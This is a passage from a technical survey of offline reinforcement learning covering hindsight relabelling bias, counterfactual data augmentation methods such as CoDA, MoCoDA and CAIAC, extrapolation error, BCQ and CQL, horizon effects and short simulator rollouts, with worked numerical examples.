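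Relabelling adds no new physical state-action pairs and never produces an impossible transition. It can still produce false values, because a hindsight goal depends on the outcome. Selection by outcome also distorted the cure rates of treatments A and B.

Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that hindsight goals cause no bias in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable from every start. They also construct a case where the method fails, in which one action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling records the action as a good way to get there, so the agent learns to choose it every time.

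*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can take a safe detour or a short path across a square with a 75% chance of stopping it. Trained with hindsight goals, the robot learned to take the short path and earned less reward. A simplified calculation shows how much relabelling can inflate the success rate. Suppose the square is just before the goal, the robot tries to cross it 100 times, and the developer relabels 80% of the attempts with the place where the robot ended up. The 25 successful attempts ended at the original goal, so they count as successes for it whether relabelled or not. Of the 75 failures, 60 get the stopping place as their new goal, and only 15 still count as failures for the original goal. The success rate for that goal in the data is then 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, instead of 25%.

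Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by mixing in random goals and giving less weight to steps whose outcome made the chosen goal more likely. Training on every goal at every step also solves the problem, because no goals have to be selected. This used to be too slow, but Matthews and colleagues built a network that outputs the values for all goals at once. With 512 goals in the game Craftax, training was only 34% slower than with one goal per step. The method requires a finite list of goals, but it covers goals the agent never reached, whereas hindsight goals always lie on the path taken, as *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) points out.

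*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabelling to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. When a robot fails at a task, the method relabels the attempt with a task the robot did accomplish.

### Swapping independent parts

Pitis and colleagues call their method for recombining recorded movements CoDA, short for counterfactual data augmentation. It relies on a *causal graph*, which has an arrow from each part of the state or action to every part of the next state that it influences. Over all situations, the graph of the two-armed robot needs arrows between the arms, because they can touch. A *local causal graph* has only the arrows that matter in one region of states, such as those where the arms are far apart. The *mask* is the same graph written as a table of ones and zeros:

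| | Left arm's next state | Right arm's next state |
|---|---|---|
| Left arm's state | 1 | 0 |
| Right arm's state | 0 | 1 |
| Left arm's action | 1 | 0 |
| Right arm's action | 0 | 1 |

CoDA then works in four steps:

1. Take two recorded transitions and compute the mask for each.
2. Find a part, such as the left arm, that is independent of the rest in both.
3. Copy the first transition, and replace that part's state, action and next state with those from the second.
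4. Compute the mask for the new state and action, and discard the result if the part is no longer independent.

The last step is needed because combining two valid records can produce an impossible one. In billiards, for example, a swap can put one ball in the path of another. Neither ball hit anything in its original record, so the copied outcome shows both rolling on when they should have collided.

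Swapping m independent parts among n transitions gives up to nᵐ combinations. For two arms, 1,000 transitions give up to 1,000,000 combinations, but these contain only 1,000 movements of each arm. These movements all come from moments when the arms did not affect each other, so they provide no information about collisions. Swapping also makes collisions rarer in the training data. If the log also held 200 transitions with contact, adding all the combinations would cut their share from 17% to 0.02%. Developers therefore limit the ratio of generated to real data.

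A mask with a missing arrow produces impossible events. If the mask has no arrow from a gripper to the cube it is pushing, CoDA can combine the push with a cube that stays still, and the agent learns that pushing has no effect. The final check uses the same mask function, so it can repeat the mistake. An unnecessary arrow does less harm, because it only rules out some valid combinations.

Even with a correct mask, combining parts of two records can produce wrong data if the records follow different physics. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. The floor is the same throughout each room, so within a room it looks independent of how things move, but combining the icy floor with a movement from the other room would be wrong.

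The mask can come from the environment's code, a hand-written rule or a trained network. For a version of the game Pong, Pitis and colleagues learned the mask from the log and trained agents offline. With 25,000 recorded transitions, agents succeeded 13.2% of the time on real data alone, 18.5% with added data from a learned simulator and 43.8% with an equal amount of CoDA data instead. With 250,000 transitions, the figures were 78.2%, 77.9% and 85.0%. In two simulated robot tasks, pushing a block and sliding two pucks, the researchers treated objects more than 10 cm apart as independent. CoDA roughly halved the experience the robot needed to learn these tasks. The experiments measured how efficiently agents learned and did not test them under conditions unlike those in training.

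### Which swaps stay within the support

The Pong results only partly support Pitis and colleagues' expectation that off-policy agents are "typically robust to distributional shift". Adding CoDA data helped at every dataset size and ratio they tried, but at all six sizes, agents trained on five generated transitions per real one did worse than agents trained on three. The difference was usually small, though with 100,000 transitions the agents scored 76.6% and 82.7% respectively. Pitis and colleagues attribute the difference to distributional shift, and they also warn that large shifts can harm off-policy algorithms that use function approximation.

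Nearly every new combination is outside the support of the log. But each arm's own state and action do appear in the log, and if the mask is right, they are enough to determine the next state.

Estimating the value correctly is harder. The Bellman target for a swapped step includes the value of the next state, which is usually a new combination too. Other swaps can supply training examples for that state if the arms are still far apart, but not if they are about to touch, and the log may contain no collision from those positions. Without such examples, the network extrapolates, and bootstrapping carries the error back to the swapped steps. Swaps are therefore safest when the parts stay independent for many steps and riskiest shortly before contact.

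Rewards can cause a similar problem. In Pong, the researchers also learned the reward function from the log. A learned reward function can be wrong about new combinations if the reward depends on several objects at once, for example on whether two cubes are both in place.

### Choosing the combinations

CoDA uses whatever combinations random swaps produce. In *MoCoDA*, Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022) instead choose the distribution of states and actions first. A learned simulator constrained by the mask then predicts the next states, and an off-policy agent trains on the result. Because MoCoDA predicts outcomes instead of copying them, it also works for parts that share a cause, such as two joints moved by one motor, which CoDA cannot separate.

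The simulator can predict an unseen combination if it has enough data on each *parent set*, the group of variables that directly influence one part of the next state. MoCoDA therefore keeps each parent set's distribution as it is in the log and otherwise combines the sets as freely as possible. In a simple navigation task, the simulator's mean squared error, multiplied by 100, was 0.23 on the log's own distribution, 0.33 on MoCoDA's and 2.03 on random states and actions. The random states and actions often included values the simulator had never been trained on.

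This scheme multiplies imbalances in the log. If each of three objects is in an unusual position 1% of the time, all three are in unusual positions in only one combination in a million. The variant MoCoDA-U makes the distribution more even. Another, MoCoDA-P, favours the combinations that matter for the target task, which the developer has to know in advance.

For their robot test, Pitis and colleagues used a simulated arm that sweeps boxes across a table with a long hook. In every recorded run, the arm moved one of two boxes to one side and left the other in the middle. In the test, it had to move both to the same side, which never happened in the recorded runs. They trained two offline algorithms, BCQ and TD3-BC, which both keep the policy close to the actions in their training data. The table gives the average success rates over three training runs.

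| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| MoCoDA-P, with box positions evened out | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| MoCoDA-P, from a simulator without the mask | 15.3% | 26.0% |

The choice of distribution and the mask both mattered. Without the mask, evening out the box positions brought no clear benefit, presumably because the simulator predicted the rarer combinations poorly. The researchers supplied the mask themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the mask has to be learned.

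A simulator has less need than a value function for training data that covers new combinations of objects. It predicts only one step, during which distant objects do not interact, so it can treat them separately. A value function cannot do this because it predicts a long future in which those objects may well collide. Pitis and colleagues therefore let the simulator generalize to new combinations and train the value function on its output.

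### Measuring what the agent influences

Learning a complete mask from a log is difficult. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, simplify the problem by assuming that objects do not affect one another, so that only the agent's actions can link them. Their method, CAIAC, measures the influence of the action on object j as

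Cʲ(s) = average over actions a of D( P(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(s′ⱼ | s) )

where s′ⱼ is the object's next state and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A trained network predicts the object's next state for each of 64 random actions, and the formula compares these predictions with their average. If the object will do the same thing whatever the robot does, C is zero. CAIAC treats an object as independent when C is below a threshold, and replaces its recorded movement with one from another moment when it was also independent. The robot's own movement and action stay as recorded.

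CAIAC skips CoDA's final check because the network would have to evaluate combinations absent from its training data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the resulting combinations may be impossible.

CAIAC was tested in a simulated kitchen. The training data included about 50 demonstrations of opening a microwave, all with a nearby cabinet open, and a similar number of moving a kettle, all with the cabinet closed. The trained robot then had to open the microwave with the cabinet closed. It failed without generated data and succeeded about 20% of the time with CoDA. With CAIAC, it did as well as on the familiar kettle task.

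A larger test used the full set of demonstrations and put each of the other objects in a random state half the time. The robot moved the kettle in 81% of trials with CAIAC, 18% with CoDA and 7% without generated data. For the microwave, the rates were 75%, 7% and 1%. On the other four tasks, CAIAC succeeded in at most 14% of trials. The demonstrations explain most of this gap, because swapping can put a recorded arm movement in a scene with different object states but cannot create a new movement. From the robot's starting posture, 60% of the demonstrations began with the microwave, 30% with the kettle, 10% with a burner and none with the other three objects.

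Armengol Urpí and colleagues also checked whether the generated events were possible. They set the kitchen simulator to each altered starting state, replayed the recorded actions and compared the results with the generated ones. Most of CAIAC's events passed this check, but most of CoDA's did not. Both methods still increased the share of possible object combinations that appeared in the data, from 30% in the log to 52% with CAIAC and 48% with CoDA. Greater coverage is therefore weak evidence of a good generator, because impossible events also increase it.

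CoDA's poor results here came from its learned mask, which often missed real influences, so they do not conflict with its success in the earlier robot tasks, where a hand-written rule supplied the mask. For CAIAC, a log of skilled behaviour alone may not be enough to learn what the agent can influence. In the kitchen tests, the researchers had to add recordings of random actions to train the influence measure, because the demonstrations contained too few.

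Performance also depended on the proportion of generated data. In the microwave test, performance improved as that proportion rose to 90%, but at 100% it fell and varied widely between runs.

### Sampling from a learned simulator

A learned simulator can predict the outcome of an action that nobody took in a recorded state, which relabelling and swapping cannot do. Unlike errors from a wrong mask, its errors have no single cause that a developer can check, and they tend to grow with the length of the rollout.

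Pitis and colleagues compared two uses of the same network in a task with bouncing balls. Agents learned poorly from data the network generated as a simulator. When the researchers used it only to infer which balls were influencing one another, the resulting CoDA data helped. The network could detect whether two balls were about to interact even where its predictions of their movement were too inaccurate to train on.

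Simulators do better when the log is small but representative. Armengol Urpí and colleagues used 4,000 recorded attempts, 30% by an expert and the rest random, to train a robot to push two cubes. Data from a learned simulator helped more than data from CAIAC. In another task, the four cubes were always in a line in the log but scattered in the test. The simulator's data then did much worse than CAIAC's, because the simulator had learned from the lined-up cubes and seldom produced other arrangements.

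Several methods generate outcomes for actions not taken while trying to keep closer to the record:

- Lee, Gong and Deng (2025), in *Counterfactual experience augmented off-policy reinforcement learning*, predict the next state with a generative network but copy the reward from the most similar real transition. They found that learned reward predictions were often far off. Copying assumes that similar transitions earn similar rewards, which is false at the edge of a target, where a small difference decides success.
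- Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ACAMDA*, first recover the causal relationships from a limited log of non-expert behaviour and then generate transitions under hypothetical actions.
- Sun, He and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning*, generate extra expert examples for an imitator. They infer the noise behind an expert's transition, apply it to a state and action from other data and predict the next state. A network trained on the few real demonstrations then chooses the "expert" action, so its mistakes become training labels.

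Newer work also combines generation with causal discovery. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) swaps state variables that have no causal link to the reward. The resulting transitions may still be impossible, because a variable that doesn't affect the current reward can affect other objects. *WhatIf* (2026) describes experiments in a robot simulator that can rerun a scene with one property changed, such as an object's mass. These pairs of runs include the true counterfactual outcome, which a log never does, so researchers can use them to train a generator and measure its errors.

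### Agents that collect their own data

The choice of generator matters less if the log leaves out the states the new policy will visit. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much an agent benefits from collecting its own data. They ran DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on rollouts from a learned simulator, on 31 tasks in robotics and simple games. An *Active* agent collected data for a million steps as it learned. A *Passive* agent trained on everything the Active agent had collected, without acting itself. A *Tandem* agent received the same training batches as the Active agent in the same order and differed only in its random starting weights.

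The offline agents did worse than the Active agent on many of the tasks, although they trained on the same data. In a maze, only the Active agent reached the goal. The typical place on its route appeared 650 times in the data, compared with 54.5 times for the Passive agent's route and 37 times for the Tandem agent's. Their counts were lower because they had wandered into parts of the maze that the Active agent rarely visited.

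Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction. Training pushes a policy toward states where the simulator wrongly predicts a high reward. The Active agent visits those states, records what happens and corrects the simulator. The same kind of error leads an offline agent to different states, and its data contain nothing to correct the error there. Giving the offline agents the Active agent's own simulator did not fully solve the problem. The performance loss was small on some tasks and large on others, so differences between the policies also played a part.

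The researchers treated the second half of the Active agent's record, when it was already skilled, as expert data. Passive agents trained only on this half performed worse than those trained on the whole record, and the simulator made larger errors in the states the first group visited. Skilled runs cover only a few ways of doing a task, so a new policy that departs slightly from them soon reaches states the simulator wasn't trained on, and its mistakes accumulate as they do in imitation learning.

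Adding exploration to data collection helped. Chen and colleagues collected data with a policy that sought out states where several models made different predictions, and Passive agents trained on these data generally did better than the agent that had collected them. On hard tasks, however, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data. When a four-legged robot had to run, a policy that combined the task's reward with an exploration bonus collected better data than one based on either alone.

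The Passive agent generally matched the Active agent when 10% of its data came from its own trials in the real environment. A more selective version collected new data only when the simulator's error on the agent's recent trials was more than 1.35 times its error on stored data. This version needed 5.67% of its data to come from the agent's own trials on average, although checking the error also required real trials.

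This study did not include goal relabelling or swapping, but a log of expert behaviour limits them too. Relabelling can use only places the expert reached as hindsight goals, and swapping can use only the positions that objects took in skilled runs. A developer who can still influence how the log is collected should therefore ask for some exploration, if it is safe. The table shows which generator suits the available data.

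| Available data | Suitable generator | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Many failed attempts, little chance in the outcomes | Hindsight goal relabelling | The reward for any goal is known |
| Many failed attempts, outcomes partly random | Relabelling with all goals, or with a correction for bias | The list of goals is finite, or the correction is accurate |
| Objects well covered separately but in few combinations | CoDA | A reliable mask, and little need to learn about contact |
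| The same, but only the agent moves objects | CAIAC | Enough varied actions to measure influence |
| Parts that share causes, or a target task that needs rare combinations | MoCoDA | A reliable mask, and enough data on each parent set |
| A small but representative log | Learned simulator | No misleading patterns in the log |
| Expert runs only | None until there are exploration data or some real trials | Collecting them is safe |

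## Training a value function on actions the data do not cover

Actions missing from the training data do the most harm when the developer fits a value function, because the Bellman update takes a maximum over all actions, including the missing ones.

### How one missing action spreads an error

Suppose a sepsis patient received a low dose of vasopressor, and doctors used only four of the 25 treatment combinations on patients in the resulting state. The training target for that dose uses the highest of the 25 estimated values in that state, but no patient outcomes support 21 of those estimates.

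Some of the network's value estimates are too high and others too low, and taking the maximum selects the high ones. If all 25 treatment combinations were equally good, and the network's errors were drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would exceed the true value by 1.97 on average. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this would raise the target for the previous step by 1.95. The target for the step before that would include most of this error, plus another from its own maximum. The policy also learns to choose the overvalued treatments.

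Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and gave three causes:

- *Absent data*: the log has no examples of a state-action pair or of similar pairs, so its estimated value can be arbitrarily wrong.
- *Model bias*: when outcomes are partly random, their frequencies in a finite log differ from their true probabilities.
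- *Training mismatch*: the network minimises its average error over the log, so it fits common pairs best, while the new policy may mostly use rare ones.

Giving more weight to the state-action pairs that the new policy prefers can reduce the training mismatch, but it cannot help with pairs that are missing from the data.

For a finite number of states, with values in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derive the error exactly. Let p be the true probability of each next state, p̂ its frequency in the log, Q̂ the value calculated from the log and a′ the policy's action in the next state. The error, ε, is the true value minus the calculated one:

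ε(s, a) = Σ [ p(s′) − p̂(s′) ] · [ r + γ Q̂(s′, a′) ] + γ Σ p(s′) · ε(s′, a′)

Both sums run over the possible next states. The first is the error that arises at this step, and the second is the error inherited from later steps. Suppose a treatment cures half of patients, a cure is worth 10 and a failure 0, and the episode then ends. If three of the four recorded patients recovered, the first sum is (0.5 − 0.75) × 10 = −2.5, so the value estimated from the log is 2.5 too high. An earlier action that always leads to this treatment inherits an error of 0.99 × −2.5, or about −2.48.

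Neural networks add errors of their own when they extrapolate. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows that value networks tend to continue a trend in a straight line beyond the range of the data. If patients did better on moderate doses than on low ones, such a network would value an extreme dose even more highly. The paper makes values fall gradually outside that range by combining rescaled rewards with layer normalisation and by penalising the values of infeasible actions.

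### A single weight that grows without limit

In a network, the same weights determine the values of many states, so updating one state's value also changes the others. This can make a small error grow without limit, even with two states and a single weight, w. In this example, each state is described by one number, its feature, which is 1 for the first state and 1.1 for the second. The estimated value of a state is w times its feature. There is only one action, every reward is zero and γ is 0.99, so both true values and the correct w are zero.

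The log contains only the step from the first state, valued at w, to the second, valued at 1.1w. The target for the first state is therefore 0.99 × 1.1w = 1.089w. Fitting the first state to this target multiplies w by 1.089, which also raises the second state's value and therefore the next target. After 100 sweeps, w has grown about 5,000-fold. If each state's value were stored separately in a table, the second state's value would have stayed at its starting point, and the first state's would have settled at 0.99 times that.

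Growth depends on the product of γ and the ratio of the features, here 0.99 × 1.1, being greater than 1. Researchers have known since the 1990s that some methods diverge in this way, as Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) point out in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*

Suppose the second state ends the episode. Adding this final step to the training data gives the second state a target of 0, which does not depend on an estimate. The least-squares fit to both targets then multiplies w by 1.089 / (1 + 1.1²) = 0.493, so the error roughly halves with each sweep. If the data contain one example of the added step for every 13 of the first step, w still shrinks, but with one for every 14 it grows by about 0.2% per sweep. The latter case is a training mismatch, because the second state is in the data but too rare to stop the growth.

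If the log has no step from the second state, a developer might generate one. The table shows how the result depends on the generated step's target, assuming equal numbers of both steps.

| Training data for the second state | Target for the second state | Effect on w |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Grows by 8.9% per sweep |
| A correct step that ends the episode with no reward | 0 | Roughly halves each sweep, towards the correct value of 0 |
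| A generated step to a third state with feature 1.21, which has no training data | 0.99 × 1.21w | Grows by 8.9% per sweep |
| A generated step that ends the episode with a false reward of 1 | 1 | Settles at 0.98 |

Adding the step to a third state only moves the gap in coverage to that state. The false reward stops the values from growing, but the agent then gives both worthless states a value of about 1. A generated transition therefore helps only if its target is sound. For the same reason, the next state matters so much in swapped data, and states that appear only at the end of a simulated rollout are a problem.

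### Two agents that learn from the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how serious these errors are in practice with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used a standard off-policy algorithm, DDPG, which trains a value network together with a policy network that outputs the action with the highest estimated value. One agent collected a million steps of experience, and another learned from that experience without acting. They repeated this with three kinds of data:

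- *Final buffer*: the collecting agent added strong random noise to its actions during training, to produce varied data. The second agent then trained on the whole record. Its value estimates were highly unstable and it performed worse than the agent that had collected the data.
- *Concurrent*: both agents trained at the same time on the same data, which the first was still collecting with a small amount of noise. The second did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while those of the first stayed stable.
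- *Imitation*: an agent that had finished training supplied a million steps of expert behaviour. The second agent soon chose actions the expert had not taken, because it overvalued them. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task.

The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same data. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that differences between the agents' initial policies were enough to cause the failure. The collecting agent's trials corrected its own overestimates but not the other agent's. Chen and colleagues later found the same weakness in their Tandem agents. A log that was enough to train the agent that collected it may therefore not be enough to train another.

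The problem occurs in the imitation test even though the data come from an expert. An expert takes few different actions in any one state, so the value network has to extrapolate to nearly all the others.

### Copying avoids the values but not the drift

A developer can avoid estimating values by training the agent to copy the recorded actions, but the agent's mistakes can still accumulate. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the H²ε bound on such mistakes over H steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that the bound assumes a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step and a policy that differs from the expert it copies with probability ε on the states the expert visits. The bound holds whatever the policy does in other states.

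The square reflects how mistakes can compound, not just a loose estimate. Ross and colleagues cite an example of sequence prediction in which each prediction uses the previous one as input. For 18 steps and an error rate of 1%, their formula gives 1.5 expected mistakes, compared with 0.18 if mistakes did not affect later steps. The extra cost is smaller when mistakes are easy to recover from. If one wrong action followed by expert behaviour adds at most u to the total cost, and the policy has error rate ε on the states it visits itself, the extra cost is at most uHε. Achieving that error rate on the policy's own states usually requires an expert who can label them, as in DAgger.

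How fast errors grow also depends on the kind of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous, such as the force a robot applies, even in systems that look easy to control. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews work by Foster and colleagues, which found that a different training loss can keep errors from growing with task length in discrete tasks. This approach requires measuring the expert's policy in a way that is infeasible for continuous control.

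### Good features and good coverage are not enough

One might hope that a better description of the states would make value estimates reliable. Wang and colleagues prove that this can fail even under favourable assumptions. Their task is to estimate the value of a given policy from a fixed log. They assume that:

- the developer knows d features for which the value function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum; and
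- the data cover all directions in the space of features as evenly as possible.

For one-step tasks, these assumptions are enough for ordinary regression to find the weights from a modest amount of data. For tasks with H steps, Wang and colleagues construct an environment in which any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as (d/2)ᴴ to estimate the policy's value to within a constant error.

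Their example has d/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state that the data never contain. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, so its estimated value is calculated from theirs. This combination multiplies the ordinary values, and any error in them, by √(d/2). The ordinary states at the preceding step can lead to the special state, so their estimated values include the larger error, and the special state at that step multiplies it again.

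With eight features, the error doubles at each step. The reward at the last step is either 1 or −1, and the algorithm has to detect whether the two are equally likely or slightly unbalanced. With H steps, an imbalance of 1 in 2ᴴ changes the policy's initial value from 0 to 1. Detecting it takes on the order of 4ᴴ samples, which is about 69 billion for 18 steps.

The second assumption requires the data to cover the features but not every state-action pair, and the special state is outside the data's support. The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee accurate values from these two assumptions alone. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a typical hospital log needs billions of records.

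Wang and colleagues describe two further conditions that make the task feasible. One is that the policy's states and actions stay close to those in the data. Their error bound includes a factor of at least 1 for the shift at each step, and these factors multiply. A factor of 1.5 at each of 18 steps gives about 1,480, so even a moderate shift can make the bound useless. The other condition, called *completeness*, is that applying the Bellman update to any weighted sum of the features gives another weighted sum of them, so the fit introduces no systematic error at any step. Developers can rarely confirm completeness for a neural network, so most methods try to keep the shift small.

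### Restricting the agent to familiar actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, limits the shift by limiting the actions. Fujimoto and colleagues first define it for a table, where the maximum in the Bellman update covers only the actions recorded in the next state. For environments with continuous actions, they use four steps:

1. Train a generative network to propose actions like those recorded in similar states.
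2. Sample several proposals, and let another network adjust each one within a small range.
3. Estimate each action's value with two value networks, giving more weight to the lower estimate.
4. Use the action with the highest resulting value in the target.

The third step favours actions that lead to familiar states, because the two networks' estimates tend to differ where data are scarce. The number of proposals and the size of the adjustments control how far the agent can depart from the log. BCQ imitates the logged behaviour if it has one proposal and no adjustment, but if both are unlimited it becomes ordinary Q-learning and extrapolation error returns.

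BCQ was the only method that matched or outperformed the behaviour policy in every test with simulated robots. Plain imitation did better than BCQ on expert data. Another test used a log from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise. BCQ performed much better than this noisy expert because the value network helped it separate good actions from bad ones.

In deterministic environments with finitely many states, the tabular version of BCQ is guaranteed to find the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. This requires every recorded next state either to end the episode or to appear elsewhere in the log as a state where an action was taken. From any recorded state, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. One example of each pair is enough because its outcome never varies. When outcomes are random, removing the error entirely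 may take infinitely many examples. The guarantee doesn't extend to the neural-network version.

BCQ avoids actions unlike the recorded ones, even when they would be better. For example, if doctors never gave a dose that would have saved more patients, BCQ won't recommend it. Xi, Tang and colleagues (2021) found in *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning* that BCQ performs poorly on logs with low average rewards. Their modified version first selects the data with higher returns.

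Generated data can widen the range of actions BCQ chooses from, as when Pitis and colleagues trained it on MoCoDA data. But BCQ's generative network learns to produce actions that are common in its training data, including those whose outcomes a simulator predicted wrongly. BCQ therefore reduces errors from the value network's extrapolation but does not protect against false transitions in the data.

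### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the value function instead of restricting the actions directly. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes these as the two usual ways to keep an offline agent near its data. A common version of CQL adds a penalty to the ordinary training error for each recorded state:

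α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log) ]

The sum runs over all actions, a_log is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The highest values contribute most to the logarithm, so minimizing the penalty lowers mainly those values and raises the value of the recorded action.

Suppose the recorded action has an estimated value of 5 and two other actions have values of 5 and 9. About 96% of the downward pressure from CQL's penalty falls on the action valued at 9. This is the right correction if the 9 is an extrapolation error, but if the action really is worth 9, CQL undervalues a good action. CQL is a form of pessimism because it accepts undervaluing some good actions to avoid overvaluing bad ones. Unlike BCQ, it can still choose an unfamiliar action if that action's estimated value remains the highest after the penalty.

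If α, the weight on the penalty, is too small, overvalued actions remain attractive, but a very large α makes the agent mostly imitate the log. Without trials in the real environment, a developer has little evidence for choosing α. If the developer treats generated transitions as recorded ones, the penalty also raises the values of the actions in them, even when the generated events are false.

Some extrapolation can be useful. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a method called DMG, which mixes the values of recorded actions with those of slightly different ones in the training target. This reduces overestimation but still lets the agent learn about actions near the data. Other methods set the penalty according to the learner's uncertainty.

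### Whether larger networks and datasets help

More data reduce extrapolation error only if they contain more examples of the relevant actions. Xi and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error that falls with the square root of the number of examples. If every state appears equally often, an action that doctors chose 1% of the time contributes a term five times as large as one they chose 25% of the time. For an action they never chose, the error has no finite bound, however many records the hospital adds under the same practice. Xi and colleagues note that some researchers expect the error to vanish with enough varied data, such as 50 million transitions per Atari game, but consider this unrealistic for costly applications.

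Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, examined what problems remain when the data cover the task. They generated datasets of up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual size, for each of four difficult simulated tasks, including moving cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid through a maze. They checked that similar data were enough for easier versions of the tasks and removed test goals that might be out of distribution.

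Park and colleagues tested four standard methods, three of them based on value learning. None solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest cube task. For one of the value-learning methods, they also increased the network to 591 million parameters, 35 times the size of a smaller version. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or even fell. Because they had deliberately removed gaps in coverage, these failures point to a problem separate from missing actions, in which small errors accumulate through bootstrapping over many steps.

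Park and colleagues tested a simpler task in which the agent had to choose the correct one of two actions in up to 4,096 states in a row, and a mistake sent it back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step targets with targets that added up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. Both methods fitted their targets about equally well, but one-step targets produced much less accurate values, especially far from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

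*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains how a value function can fit the data well and still have this error. For a fixed sequence of actions with known outcomes, the error in the value at any step is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that step to the end. If each of 4,000 steps is wrong by only 0.01 in the same direction, the first value is wrong by 40. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum should grow only with the square root of the sequence's length. But in a version of the same task, the value error grew about 1,000-fold when the length rose from 512 to 4,096. The sum of random errors of a fixed size would have grown less than threefold, so the one-step errors must have become larger, more consistent in direction, or both.

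Longer targets reduce the number of estimates in the chain, but they include the rewards of any bad actions in the log. When Xu and colleagues added wrong actions to the data, the 64-step method became very inaccurate. Their method, HQL, extends a target through a recorded action only if the action's estimated value is at least as high as that of every alternative sampled from a model of the behaviour policy. In their robot tests, 77% of targets still covered only one step. HQL chooses which targets to extend using the same value function it is training, so a wrong ranking can still extend the wrong targets.

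*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that dividing a long task into short segments can permanently discard information needed to choose the best policy. Park and colleagues found that shortening the problem with longer targets and policies that use intermediate goals greatly improved results, but no method mastered all four of their tasks, even with a billion transitions.

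Evidence on network size is mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that enlarging a value network often makes it worse, through overfitting and unstable training. Newer designs reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. For imitation learning, *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) found that performance on simulated robot tasks kept improving as networks grew to about 500 million parameters. But increasing the data from 10,000 to 50,000 episodes slightly reduced performance on one task, and the drop persisted with a network of 540 million parameters.

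Park and Levine also trained policies on a continuous supply of new demonstrations, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. Part of the reason is that each demonstration followed a plan that could not be inferred from the current state. A policy that chose one action at a time could not reproduce such plans, and when it departed from them, it reached unfamiliar states.

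Letting the agent interact with the environment made a larger difference in Xu and colleagues' tests. After a million training steps on logged data, HQL succeeded in an average of 40% of trials across six groups of simulated robot tasks. After another million steps, during which the agent could act and collect new data, it succeeded in 74%. In the largest maze for a four-legged robot, the success rate rose from 1% to 87%.

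## Choosing how far to roll out a learned simulator

A learned simulator lets the agent try actions that are missing from the log, which should remove the main cause of extrapolation error. The developer then has to choose how many steps each rollout runs. The simulator's errors accumulate over a long rollout, but with a short one, most of the training target is the estimated value of the state where the rollout stops, and there may be no data to support that estimate.

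### Short rollouts from logged states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. Most offline methods that use a simulator share its basic procedure:

1. Fit several neural networks to the log, each of which predicts the next state and reward.
2. Pick a logged state at random.
3. Let the current policy act in the simulator for k steps from that state, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step.
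4. Repeat this from many other logged states and store the results.
5. Train the value function and the policy on the stored steps, usually mixed with logged data, and return to the second step with the new policy.

MBPO itself also collects new real experience between rounds, which offline versions cannot do.

If rollouts start from logged states, their length doesn't depend on the length of the task. If every rollout began at the start of a 1,000-step task, the simulator would have to run for 900 steps to produce one training example for step 900. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the log both determines where the simulator is accurate and supplies the starting states. The longer the rollouts, the more the generated data can differ from the log.

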